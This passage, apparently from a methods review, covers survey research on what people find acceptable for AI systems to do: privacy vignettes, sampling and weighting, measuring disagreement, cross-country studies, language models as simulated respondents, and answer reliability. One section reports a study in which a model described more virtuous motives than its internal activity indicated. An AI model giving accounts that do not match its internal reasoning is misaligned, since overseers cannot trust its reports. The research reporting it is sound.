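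The order of the details also makes the results hard to interpret. Every vignette began with the recipient, location, purpose and content, and ended with consent, anonymisation and identifying details. Only the last three factors had significant effects. People may care more about safeguards, or they may have skipped to the last few sentences before answering. Because the order never changed, the results cannot separate these explanations. The German experiments on order don't clearly favour either one, because they found no general advantage for any position.

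#### Recipients and purposes that suit each other

Even if participants read every word, the model could have missed what they cared about, because it left out interactions between recipient and purpose. Suppose, for example, that each of the seven recipients has a different suitable purpose, and that people rate these seven pairs 20 points higher than all others. Every recipient's average rises by the same 20 / 8 = 2.5 points, so the recipient has no main effect. The averages for seven of the eight purposes rise by 20 / 7 ≈ 2.9 points and the eighth doesn't rise, so the purposes differ by less than 3 points.

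Tran and colleagues had enough data to detect a 20-point difference between pairs of recipient and purpose. Each of the 7 × 8 = 56 pairs received about 160 ratings, which gives its average a margin of error of about 5 points. The researchers avoided complex combinations to limit false discoveries, but a single omnibus test of all the recipient–purpose interactions would largely prevent that problem.

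However, hidden interactions do not explain why the direct effect of leaving users uninformed was only 4 points. The small effects across the whole survey and the influence of general attitudes suggest that many participants based their answers mainly on their overall view of data sharing. It is unclear whether they did so because they objected to all the vignettes or because they skimmed them.

The data are public, so other researchers could run the missing tests by comparing the size of the effects in the first and last ten vignettes and testing the interaction between recipient and purpose. Testing the effect of position would take a new survey that randomises the order.

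A different format might also help. *Exploring Users' Contextual Privacy Perspectives to Support GenAI Governance* (Frik, Alhaidary and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned survey in which each participant imagines using an AI tool for one fixed purpose and sees only four vignettes. Participants rate five recipients side by side, separately for the data they provided and for what the tool generated. This format should make differences between recipients easier to notice, but it could also exaggerate them, as the lists in the smart home survey may have done.

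### Conduct other than sharing information

AI systems also offer unrequested help, watch for emergencies and alert other people. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 US adults about four such services in April 2026. Each service had three versions, provided by a chatbot, an autonomous robot or a robot that a person controls remotely. Every participant rated all 12 scenarios and was told to assume that the AI performed at least as well as an average human.

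These are the average ratings of whether people would actively seek out the service for themselves, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| What the AI does | Chatbot | Autonomous robot | Remotely controlled robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts the user when an elderly parent falls at home | 71 | 67 | 63 |
| Gives directions to a confused hospital visitor | 63 | 57 | 53 |
| Alerts a patient's care team to severe emotional distress | 55 | 53 | 53 |
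| Suggests a break to a user who is overwhelmed with work at home | 53 | 49 | 43 |

The service mattered more than the type of machine. Averaged over the three machines, the fall alert scored 19 points higher than the suggestion to take a break. Averaged over the four services, chatbots scored about 8 points higher than remotely controlled robots.

It is harder to say why people preferred some services, because the setting, the stakes and the AI's task all change together and their separate effects cannot be measured. The two home services came first and last, so the setting alone cannot explain the ranking. Higher stakes went with higher ratings at home but lower ratings in the hospital. Both of the lowest-rated services monitor people's emotions, so people may dislike this, but testing that would require a survey that varied emotional monitoring separately.

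People were also, on average, 20 points more positive about a service existing for others than about seeking it out themselves. The gap between the best-rated and worst-rated services was 13 points on the question about others, compared with 19 on the question about themselves. Someone without an elderly parent has no use for a fall alert but may still approve of it, so the question about others comes closer to measuring what people find acceptable. However, people can be glad that a service exists without believing that it follows a norm.

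Ratings varied at least as much between people as between services. The quarter of participants who rated their own knowledge of AI lowest gave an average of 45 for seeking out the services, compared with 72 for the quarter who rated their knowledge highest.

The survey of 432 adults about relational norms also went beyond data sharing, but it covered broad functions such as care and authority. Neither survey varied whether an AI lies, refuses a request, reports wrongdoing or acts without permission. Results about data sharing cannot show how people would judge these actions, because the judgments depend on different details. For example, a user's permission can make it acceptable for an AI to share her appointments, but has little bearing on whether it should report her for fraud. A survey about reporting would have to vary how serious the harm is and how certain the AI is that it happened.

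### How fine a distinction the data support

The best-supported context effect is that people find sharing information more acceptable when it fits the recipient's function. Surveys on mobile apps and voice assistants both found this effect, despite using different questions and formats, and it was large in the voice assistant survey. It is also the effect contextual integrity predicts most directly. A designer therefore has good evidence for letting a navigation service, but not a game, receive location data.

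Telling people about the use of their data also improved ratings in several surveys, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Ratings rose by about 4 points in the surveys of Facebook and ChatGPT users. Abdi and colleagues found much larger effects when they listed notice and other protections beside an option with no protection. Close relationships had a very large effect, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the side-by-side lists in the same survey.

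Differences between types of institution were often small when researchers averaged over the other factors. Advertising agencies were a clear exception in the smart home survey, but personalised advertising had no detectable effect in the survey of ChatGPT users. Most of these surveys used American respondents, although Vitak et al. (2023) also looked for contextual effects in the Netherlands.

Abdi and colleagues tried to turn their ratings into general rules for default settings by looking for details that led to the same verdict in about two-thirds of cases. Two of the rules are that sharing with a partner is acceptable and that sharing banking data with another person is unacceptable. These rules conflict when an assistant has to decide whether to share a user's bank details with her partner. Overall, 29% of the non-neutral ratings contradict the rule about partners. The survey's averages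 for specific combinations of details are more useful here, because several hundred people rated each scenario.

The data therefore support some distinctions based on two details, such as location data in a navigation app or email in a music app, but provide much less evidence about combinations of three or more. For instance, none of these surveys shows whether a coworker's reason for asking about Ruth's appointments matters less once she has given permission.

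There is also little evidence about the AI's own role. The surveys of apps and voice assistants varied the software's function, but in most cases a company collected the data or the system passed it on automatically. None compared a tutor, a health coach and a workplace assistant that each had to decide whether to answer the same request.

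## Choosing whom to ask and handling disagreement

Most of the surveys described so far sampled Americans, whose norms may not be the ones an AI system should follow. The respondents may also disagree too much to share a norm.

### Which population to ask

Suppose Ruth's manager asks the workplace AI assistant which medicine Ruth takes. Researchers could show this vignette to at least five populations, and each population's responses would help answer a different research question.

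| Population | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | What does society at large accept? | Many respondents have never used such an assistant |
| Users of the assistant | What do the people who rely on it accept? | People who refuse to use it have no say |
| People affected by its acts | What do those who bear the consequences accept? | No list of them exists from which to draw a sample |
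| Members of a profession, such as company doctors | What does the role require? | They may favour what makes their own work easier |
| People in one country | What is acceptable under one set of laws and customs? | The answer may not hold elsewhere |

AI companies can most easily ask their own users. For example, beSpacific's *What 81,000 people want from AI* repeats Anthropic's announcement that its AI interviewer had talked to tens of thousands of Claude users in 159 countries. Such interviews leave out people who avoid AI because they object to it.

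Users are probably more accepting than the public, too. *Why (not) use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) asked 197 people whether companies should develop various AI systems. The share in favour rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a scale of how often people used generative AI. This may be because people who approve of AI use it more, or because using it makes them more accepting.

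An assistant's behavior can affect people who don't use it. If Ruth tells the assistant about a coworker's divorce, the coworker has the most to lose but may never have used the assistant. Managers and employees may both use it, but managers mostly ask for information and employees are mostly its subject. An average across all users would mainly reflect the employees, who outnumber the managers, and would hide any disagreement between the two groups. The researchers should therefore sample both groups and report their answers separately.

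### Random samples and paid panels

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being selected, as when researchers draw names at random from a population register. In an opt-in panel, people sign up to answer surveys for money, and researchers invite members until they have enough of each age and gender.

Opt-in panels are cheap and fast, which helps when a survey needs thousands of ratings. But their members choose to join, and someone who hates giving personal information to companies is unlikely to join a panel that pays for it. A privacy survey may therefore miss the people with the strongest objections. Probability samples have a milder form of this problem because many of the people selected refuse to take part.

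A larger panel does not remove the bias caused by who chooses to join. Suppose a tenth of the public would ever join a panel, and these people rate the manager's request 20 points higher on average than everyone else does. The panel's average is then 0.9 × 20 = 18 points above the public's, whether 200 or 200,000 members answer.

Opt-in panels are safer for measuring the effect of a detail than the level of approval. Suppose panel members rate the doctor at 80 and the manager at 50, while everyone else rates them at 60 and 30. Replacing the doctor with the manager lowers the rating by 30 points in both groups. Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, relied on this kind of reasoning when he recruited people from a commercial panel in three countries. He interpreted the effects of the details but warned against applying the averages to whole populations.

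But a designer usually needs the averages. An assistant that shares whatever gets an average rating of 50 or more would answer the manager if it used the panel's ratings, but refuse if it used everyone else's. A panel good enough for studying effects may therefore be too unrepresentative for setting an AI system's behaviour.

### Weighting and poststratification

Researchers can partly correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to groups that are too small in it. Suppose 50 panel members rate one context:

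| Group | Ratings | Average | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, under 50 | 30 | 62 | 60% | 25% | 0.42 |
| Degree, 50 or over | 10 | 55 | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |
| No degree, under 50 | 8 | 42 | 16% | 25% | 1.56 |
| No degree, 50 or over | 2 | 10 | 4% | 35% | 8.75 |

To find the weight for each group's ratings, the researchers divide the group's share of the population, taken from a census, by its share of the sample. The unweighted average of the 50 ratings is 55, but the weighted average is 38.

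The weighted average depends heavily on two people. Together they count for 35% of the result, so if they happen to be unusually strict, the estimate will be much too low. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted ratings that would be as precise:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 50² / 183.5 ≈ 14

Multilevel regression with poststratification reduces this dependence by adding partial pooling. It has three steps:

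1. Fit a multilevel model that predicts ratings from the respondents' characteristics as well as from the vignette.
2. Use the model to estimate the average rating in every group, including groups with few respondents.
3. Multiply each estimate by the group's share of the population and add up the results.

In the example, older people with a degree rate the context 7 points lower than younger people with a degree. If age has the same effect among people without a degree, the older ones should average 42 − 7 = 35. The model combines this prediction with the group's two ratings, which average 10. With the same spreads as in Ruth's survey (30 points between individual ratings and 10 points between groups and their predictions), that average gets a weight of 0.18. The group's estimate is then 0.18 × 10 + 0.82 × 35, or about 30.

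If the other three groups keep their own averages, the estimate for the population is:

0.25 × 62 + 0.15 × 55 + 0.25 × 42 + 0.35 × 30 ≈ 45

A real model would also adjust the other groups slightly, and it might divide people into hundreds of groups by age, gender, education and region.

Both methods assume that the people in each group who answered resemble those who did not. Suppose that, among older people without a degree, those who join panels would average 30 and the rest would average 10. The final estimate will then be about 7 points too high. Researchers also need to know each group's size in the population. A census records age and education but not distrust of AI, and nobody counts the people whose information an AI assistant passes on.

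Neither method can identify Nigerian norms from American answers or correct for a question that respondents misread. When people disagree, both methods only estimate the average more accurately, and that average may not be a norm that anybody holds.

### Averages that hide a split

The following sets of ten ratings all have an average of 50:

| Ratings | Standard deviation | Below 40 | 40 to 60 | Above 60 |
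|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 45, 45, 50, 50, 50, 50, 55, 55, 60 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5, 15, 25, 35, 45, 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | 29 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 50 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

When everyone answers near 50, they may all mean "it depends". Researchers can check by adding the detail they suspect is missing. If ratings rise to 90 when Ruth has given permission and fall to 10 when she has asked for privacy, people share a norm with a condition attached. If half the respondents choose 0 and half choose 100 whatever details the researchers add, there is no shared norm. Evenly spread ratings could mean people have many different views or formed an opinion on the spot.

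Mun and colleagues' survey contains a real example of a split. They gave 100 people descriptions of AI systems that would take over five jobs, and another 97 people descriptions of five personal health tools. Participants said whether each system should exist, how confident they were, and whether they would use it. They also explained their answers. These are the results for the jobs:

| Job | Develop it (%) | Would use it (%) | Confidence about development (1 to 5) | Reasons based on a rule (%) |
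|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT support specialist | 83 | 89 | 3.9 | 8 |
| Telemarketer | 63 | 46 | 4.0 | 11 |
| Interviewer for government benefits | 58 | 61 | 3.8 | 20 |
| Lawyer | 52 | 56 | 3.9 | 22 |
| Elementary school teacher | 38 | 43 | 4.1 | 30 |

The researchers coded "no" as −1 and "yes" as +1, and the lawyer's average was 0.04. Participants were about as confident about the lawyer as about the IT specialist, which most of them supported. The near-zero average therefore seems to reflect a split between fairly confident supporters and opponents rather than indifference.

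Participants' reasons help explain the disagreement. Some weighed costs and benefits, such as better access to legal advice, while others appealed to a rule, such as that a human should do the job. People who gave rule-based reasons were less likely to support developing the system. Mun and colleagues suggest that people agree more when they reason in the same way, but the telemarketer is a counterexample. About 86% of the reasons people gave in that case concerned costs and benefits, yet their answers, weighted by confidence, were more divided than for any other system.

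Participants also had to complete a sentence about what would change their minds. One supporter of an AI teacher would oppose it if schools used it to replace teachers and save money. Another participant would accept the benefits interviewer if it screened applications but did not decide them. Some of these people may therefore disagree less than their yes-or-no answers suggest. A factorial vignette survey could vary whether the AI makes the final decision and test whether supporters and opponents agree more when it does not. It would also show what people think of particular acts, which Mun and colleagues did not ask about.

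### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure is the share of people on each side, with a middle band that the researchers define before they see the data. For answers that are simply for or against something, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, use a controversy score:

controversy = smaller of (number in favour, number against) / total number of mentions

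The score is 0 when everyone is on the same side and 0.5 when people split evenly. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale applied it to answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, who had written a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. These are some of the results:

| Characteristic of the AI | In favour | Mixed | Against | Controversy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 729 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
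| Tries to influence users or is biased | 12 | 5 | 265 | 0.04 |
| Has guardrails against harmful content | 106 | 18 | 38 | 0.23 |
| Behaves like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 | 0.33 |

The score is unreliable for topics that few people mention. "Spiritual life" reached the maximum of 0.5 because one person wanted it and one did not. Open answers are also hard to interpret when people leave a topic out. Truthfulness was the only characteristic that more than a quarter of participants requested, but the 51% who did not mention it presumably don't want an AI that lies.

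People who use the same word can also want different behavior from an AI. Some participants who wanted truthfulness asked for the consensus of experts, while others wanted unpopular views that they thought AI models suppress. An assistant could not always satisfy both groups. Conversely, people who seem to disagree may accept the same behavior. One participant wrote that the AI should "never sound human, unless otherwise asked". That person and someone who wants a humanlike companion might both accept an assistant that sounds neutral until the user asks for something else.

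When researchers have numerical ratings from several groups, they can divide the disagreement into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' averages

Suppose half the respondents are employees, whose ratings average 30, and half are managers, whose ratings average 70. The standard deviation within each group is 20, so the variance within groups, which is the standard deviation squared, is 20² = 400. Each group's average is 20 points from the overall average of 50, so the variance between groups is also 400. Measured by variance, half of the disagreement is between employees and managers, and each group may have its own norm.

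If both groups average 50 with a standard deviation of 28, the total variance is nearly the same, at 784, but none of it is between groups. Separate results for employees and managers would then show no difference. Part of the variance within groups is response error, so it overstates how much people really disagree. The remaining individual differences matter for training AI models on data such as the CIDER dataset.

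### Comparing groups fairly

The choice of reference level, which can make interactions hard to read, can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose people in two countries rate how acceptable it is to share medical data with three recipients:

| Recipient | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 80 | 60 |
| Company researchers | 60 | 60 |
| Public agency | 50 | 50 |

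People in Country A and Country B both rate companies at 60, but they rate university researchers at 80 and 60 respectively. With university researchers as the reference level, the effect of "company" is therefore −20 in Country A and 0 in Country B, which a reader could mistake for greater hostility to companies in Country A.

The marginal means in the table show this directly, as long as people in both countries rate the same mix of scenarios. But if people in one country tend to give higher ratings to everything, their marginal means will all be higher even when they hold the same views as people in the other country.

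### Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom

Gerdon's experiment is one of the few to compare norms about data across countries using the same vignettes. In each vignette, someone uses people's data for research or public planning. For example, university researchers use digital patient records to study diseases. The vignettes varied three factors:

- **Data type:** health, location, household energy use or social media.
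- **Recipient:** university researchers, researchers at an internet company, or a public agency.
- **Condition:** the person has to agree first, the person can refuse, or the person can refuse and an independent ethics committee also has to approve.

Gerdon left out public agencies for social media data, so there were 33 vignettes. Each person rated how appropriate four of them were, one for each data type, on a seven-point scale. He surveyed 1,682 people in December 2022 and 1,795 in May 2023, and 1,110 of them took part both times.

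The type of data had the largest effect. People in Germany and Spain found using health data more acceptable than using energy data, whereas people in the UK made little distinction between the two in December. People in all three countries were less willing to accept the use of location data. Social media data received the lowest ratings, but those vignettes always came last, which may partly explain the result.

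The ranking of recipients by acceptability also differed between countries. Respondents in Spain accepted sharing with public agencies about as much as sharing with researchers, or slightly more, but respondents in Germany accepted it less. Overall, respondents in the UK were the most accepting and those in Germany the least. An AI system that copied British norms for public agencies could therefore share more than Germans accept. But the differences between recipients were mostly small, so the survey does not support detailed rules for each country.

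Gerdon also tested whether people in more individualistic countries want more control over their data. A common measure of national culture rates the UK, but not Spain, as highly individualistic. Yet people in the UK did not consistently favour consent requirements more than people in Spain did. Researchers therefore cannot reliably predict a country's norms from a general cultural label such as "individualistic".

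Average ratings changed little over the five months, but ratings for some combinations moved in opposite directions. In the UK, people became less accepting of companies using health data and more accepting of universities doing so. Researchers who looked only at the average for health data would have missed both changes.

### Delegating social roles in 35 countries

*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, which found wide differences in how willing people are to give AI a social role. The researchers surveyed 30,994 internet users and weighted their answers to match national populations. Respondents agreed or disagreed with one statement about each role.

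| AI's role | Average of the countries (%) | Lowest country (%) | Highest country (%) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 76 | 51 | 89 | 4 |
| Mental health adviser | 61 | 33 | 86 | 8 |
| Teacher of the respondent's child | 50 | 25 | 77 | 14 |
| Doctor | 45 | 26 | 71 | 15 |

The role clearly mattered, but the wording of the questions may explain part of the ranking. The "companion" would support the respondent in "day-to-day tasks", so it sounds more like a personal assistant than a friend. The mental health question was only about a "minor" problem, while the doctor would make a diagnosis.

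The most and least willing countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for gender, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction, optimism and trust in online information. The reported figures imply that differences between countries accounted for only about 8% of the variation that these characteristics left unexplained, on the scale of the statistical model. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for about 44%. Someone's country therefore helps predict their willingness, but people in the same country still disagree widely.

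Some of the 30 points may also come from people in some countries being quicker to agree with any statement, since all four statements were in favour of AI. The survey also measured personal willingness, not norms. Its results are a good reason to survey each country separately, but a designer can't use the percentages as national standards.

Countries seem to agree more about long-established everyday norms. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations, such as laughing at a funeral or arguing in a library. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) reports that the similarities between societies were much greater than the differences. This agreement may not carry over to norms for AI, which societies have had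 less time to settle on.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to collect norms for AI from around the world was the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT launched in 2016. Visitors saw a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone and chose which of two groups it should spare. The groups differed in features such as size, age, gender and social status. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *Nature* in 2018. People mostly preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

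The visitors had chosen to take part, and many were young men, so they were not representative of their countries. The huge number of decisions made chance errors tiny but did not correct this bias.

Visitors also had to choose one group to spare, which can make a minority view look like a shared norm. Suppose 80% of people think the car should ignore age, so they choose at random, while 20% want to spare the young. The young then win 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60% of the choices, which looks like a general preference for the young. In 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people the option of treating everyone equally, and people tended to choose it.

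Some researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models. Others have moved on to everyday situations, which people and AI systems face far more often than unavoidable accidents with a choice of victims. AI assistants, for example, constantly have to decide what information to pass on.

### Language models as simulated respondents

Even a survey of everyday situations can cover only some of the contexts an AI system will encounter. Researchers could ask a language model to predict how people would rate the remaining contexts. This costs very little and would also work for contexts that arise after the survey ends.

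The best evidence for this idea comes from everyday norms in the United States. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of 37 behaviours in 15 situations. They asked four models to predict the average rating for each of the 555 combinations. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings, and the other three models beat at least 98% of participants.

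On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4.5's predictions were off by about 8 points on average. The average of ten ratings in Ruth's survey would typically miss the true value by about as much. The models predicted an average while the participants gave their own opinions, so the comparison with individual people is less impressive than it sounds.

The models also made similar mistakes, so averaging their predictions would not remove the errors. Americans rated reading in church at 6.4 out of 9, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7, and two of the other models also predicted ratings that were too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants, unlike the models, thought of reading hymns or scripture.

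Models do much worse at predicting how societies differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with the survey of 90 societies. The estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the human averages did. If approval of a behaviour were 20 in one society and 80 in another, a model that shrank differences this much would estimate about 36 and 64.

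The models also often failed to identify which societies were stricter. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues correlated the models' estimates with the human averages across societies. The typical correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. It was higher for kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in these behaviours. Asking in the local language improved the estimates only modestly. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers closely resembled their answers for the United States.

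The human data are imperfect because at least 55% of the respondents were students and the samples were not random. But correcting for chance errors raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly helped. The newest models in the test date from early 2026, so later ones may do better.

These results are compatible with the success in the United States, because a model can score well within one country by rating shouting at a funeral as worse than talking in a park. To predict national differences, it has to predict whether Algerians and Saudis judge the same behaviour differently, and none of the four models reproduced the measured difference between those two countries. Language models are therefore more useful for filling gaps in a survey of one well-documented population than for replacing a survey of another population.

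Language models can also misjudge why people act, which matters for norms about reporting wrongdoing. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) had models read about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services nobody provided. The physician either stays silent or reports the colleague internally, to the authorities or to a newspaper. The models rated the physician's possible motives on a six-point scale, and Wu and Shi compared the models' ratings with those of human participants.

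When the physician reported the fraud, the models rated his concern for others higher than people did, and his self-interest and wish to harm the colleague lower. Four Claude models from 2026, for instance, rated his concern for others 0.6 to 1.6 points higher. The models reproduced some human patterns, such as rating malice higher when he went to the press.

The difference was clearer in a similar scenario about an insurance company, where people and a smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, described the employee's motives in their own words. Between 9% and 16% of people mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of the model's answers. The model could recognise malice when given a reason for it. After the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, 55% to 93% of its answers mentioned such a motive.

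Wu and Shi also examined Gemma's internal activity. They found little sign that it was hiding suspicions of malice, so telling it to be more candid might not help. But it reported more duty and concern for others than its internal activity indicated.

The motives people see behind an action can affect whether they find it acceptable. If simulated respondents assume that whoever reports fraud means well, they may approve of reporting in cases where human respondents would suspect the reporter of wanting revenge. Researchers would need human ratings to find out whether this happens, particularly when an AI does the reporting.

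Strimling et al. and Eriksson et al. both asked models for averages, so neither study shows whether models can predict disagreement. A model could correctly predict an average of 50 without distinguishing between a case where everyone thinks "it depends" and one where two camps reject each other's view. Designers need to know that a context divides people before they decide what an assistant should do there, although that decision is a separate one.

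It is safer to combine a language model's predictions with human ratings through partial pooling. Ruth's researchers could have people rate a random selection of contexts and measure the model's typical error. If that error is 10 points, ten human ratings of a new context get a weight of 0.53, as before. If it is 20 points, perhaps because the respondents live in another country, the human ratings get a weight of 20² / (20² + 30²/10) ≈ 0.82.

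## Checking whether people give the same answer twice

Suppose a respondent reads that the assistant has told Ruth's manager which medicine Ruth takes, and rates this at 60. Ten minutes later, the respondent sees the same vignette and rates it at 45. The respondent's opinion has probably not changed in that time, so at least one of the ratings does not reflect it accurately. Researchers cannot detect this inconsistency if they ask every question only once.

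Answers to the same vignette can differ for several reasons, which researchers detect by repeating the question after different intervals.

| Reason | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Response error | She misreads "manager" as "coworker" | Ask the same people again in the same session |
| Drift | A quarrel at work makes her stricter for a week | Ask the same people again after days or weeks |
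| Change in the norm | A widely reported leak turns most people against such assistants | Ask again after months or years, and include vignettes that the leak should not affect |

Whatever makes a person's ratings differ over a short interval also affects ratings taken further apart. Suppose the difference between two ratings by the same person has a standard deviation of about 21 points within a session and about 25 points after two weeks. If error within a session is unrelated to drift in opinion over the two weeks, their variances add, so drift contributes √(25² − 21²) ≈ 14 points. Researchers who asked again only after two weeks would attribute all 25 points to changing opinions.

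Error and drift raise some people's ratings and lower others', so they largely cancel out in an average, whereas a change in the norm shifts the average.

### The same choice moments apart

The largest test of response error comes from political science. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint studies on topics such as housing developments, climate agreements and immigration. They collected answers from 9,472 people across 13 surveys. In the main test, respondents chose one option from each of five pairs, then saw the first pair again with left and right swapped.

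When a question was repeated, people chose the same option 77% of the time on average, with the eight studies ranging from 73% to 81%. Choosing at random would give 50%. The researchers had already removed people who failed an attention check, and none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated question.

In a separate survey, respondents answered the same questions twice, about a week apart. They repeated 80% of their choices between candidates, but between 87% and 97% of their answers to simpler, direct questions about party and policy. Realistic choices with many details seem to produce less reliable answers.

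### Correcting for response error

Repeat agreement can be used to estimate how often people give the wrong answer. Suppose respondents say whether an act is acceptable, yes or no, and each answer has the same chance t of being the opposite of what the person really thinks. Her two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

repeat agreement = (1 − t)² + t²

Solving for t gives:

t = (1 − √(2 × repeat agreement − 1)) / 2

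With 75% repeat agreement, t = (1 − √0.5) / 2 ≈ 0.146, so about one answer in seven is wrong. This error rate is lower than the 25% of pairs that disagree because one wrong answer is enough to make a pair disagree.

Wrong answers pull the observed approval towards 50%. If 64 of 100 people really approve, about 9 of them will say no by mistake, while about 5 of the 36 who disapprove will say yes. The survey then shows 60% approval. Reversing this calculation gives Clayton and colleagues' corrections:

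true approval = (observed approval − t) / (1 − 2t)

true effect = observed effect / (1 − 2t)

An observed approval of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.146) / 0.707 ≈ 64%, and an observed effect of 20 points becomes about 28 points. The correction grows quickly as agreement falls:

| Repeat agreement | Error rate t | Observed approval of 60% becomes | Observed effect of 20 points becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 61% | 22 |
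| 80% | 0.11 | 63% | 26 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 64% | 28 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 72% | 45 |

The margin of error grows too. A 5-point margin around the observed effect becomes at least 7 points when agreement is 75%, and uncertainty about t widens it further.

Comparisons between groups need a separate error rate for each group. Suppose replacing the doctor with the manager lowers approval by 18 points among older respondents and 16 among younger ones, so older people seem to care slightly more about who receives the information. If repeat agreement is 85% for the older group and 70% for the younger, the corrected effects are about 22 and 25 points, so younger people now seem to care more. In their eight studies, Clayton and colleagues found that younger, male and non-white respondents often gave less reliable answers. The correction enlarged about 82% of the differences between groups, shrank about 12%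 and reversed about 5%.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how often people would give the same answer twice, even if the survey never repeated a question. They compare pairs of choices by the same person, plot how often the answers agree against the number of details that differ between the questions, and extend the line back to zero differences. The estimate came close to the direct measurement in all eight studies, but the method has not been shown to work for ratings of AI conduct.

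### When a single error rate is wrong

The formula fails in clear-cut cases. With t = 0.146, it turns an observed approval of 95% into 114%, which is impossible. If one answer in seven were wrong in every context, observed approval could never exceed about 85%. People must therefore make fewer mistakes when the answer seems obvious to them.

Clayton and colleagues nevertheless found little sign that the error rate depends on content. They measured repeat agreement for 48 pairs of news articles in two separate samples, and a pair's agreement in one sample correlated only weakly with its agreement in the other (0.23). But choosing between a story about celebrity dating and one about losing weight is rarely as clear-cut as deciding whether an assistant may tell a stranger where Ruth is.

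Clayton and colleagues report some exceptions in their supplement. When candidates had no party label and held a mix of liberal and conservative positions, repeat agreement after a week was 66% to 73%. For candidates with consistent positions, it was 78% to 82%. The researchers regard the mixed candidates as unrealistic, but mixed signals may be common in vignettes about AI, such as a helpful purpose combined with a request for privacy.

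The correction can also go wrong when mistakes depend on people's views. It assumes that approvers and disapprovers make mistakes equally often on average, even if some individuals make more than others. But people who reject all sharing on principle may rarely make mistakes, while those who weigh each case may make them often. The corrected estimate of approval would then be wrong even if the overall error rate were right.

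Some people who change their answer have not made a mistake. A respondent who finds both options equally good may pick either one, and Clayton and colleagues accept that their correction should not be used if that is the only reason for the changes. They consider this unlikely in most conjoint surveys. Repeat agreement also can't detect mistakes that people make both times. For example, a respondent who always takes "health coach" to mean a human trainer will still give matching answers.

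### Why ratings are different

Ruth's respondents give ratings from 0 to 100, not yes-or-no answers. If the errors in these ratings average zero, they cancel out over many ratings. The average rating for a context and the average effect of a detail are then unbiased, so dividing them by 1 − 2t would introduce an error.

Random error still makes each rating less precise. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 15 points and ratings of a vignette have a total standard deviation of 30 points. Error then accounts for 15² / 30² = 25% of the variance, and people's settled judgements have a standard deviation of √(30² − 15²) ≈ 26 points.

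For an average of ten ratings, removing all response error would narrow the margin of error only from 19 to 16 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between people, so recruiting more respondents helps more than asking the same ones repeatedly. Repeated questions are more useful for an assistant that adapts to one user, because a single rating could easily be 29 points away from that user's settled judgement. Averaging four of the user's ratings would reduce this to about 15 points if the errors were independent.

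The errors do not always average zero. Someone whose settled judgement is 0 can only err upwards, so averages for acts that most people reject outright will be slightly too high. Turning ratings into yes-or-no answers also creates bias. If everyone's settled rating is 60 and the error is 15 points, about a quarter of the ratings will fall below 50, and a report on the share of people who "accept" the act would wrongly count those people as opponents.

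Clayton and colleagues studied only choices between two options. They expect response error to cause more bias in ratings and call for separate tests, so researchers should not apply the 77% figure to a survey like Ruth's.

### Moral choices over two weeks

Two studies by overlapping teams asked people the same moral questions over several days. Both concerned a human decision about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

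For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another. Participants could complete up to ten sessions of 60 choices each in two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, but the order of the patients and of their details varied. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people from the first study and 52 from the second, who had each given at least 300.

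They measured stability as the share of times a person chose the patient she chose more often. In the second study, the results were very different for cases on which participants agreed and cases that divided them:

| Type of case | Participants choosing the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed (three cases) | 99% or more | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Controversial (three cases) | 53% to 72% | 85.8% to 87.9% |

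Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues found that answers to controversial cases changed around 10% to 18% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with repeat agreement. A person who gives her usual answer 86% of the time would give the same answer twice in about 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76% of pairs, which is close to the result for political choices.

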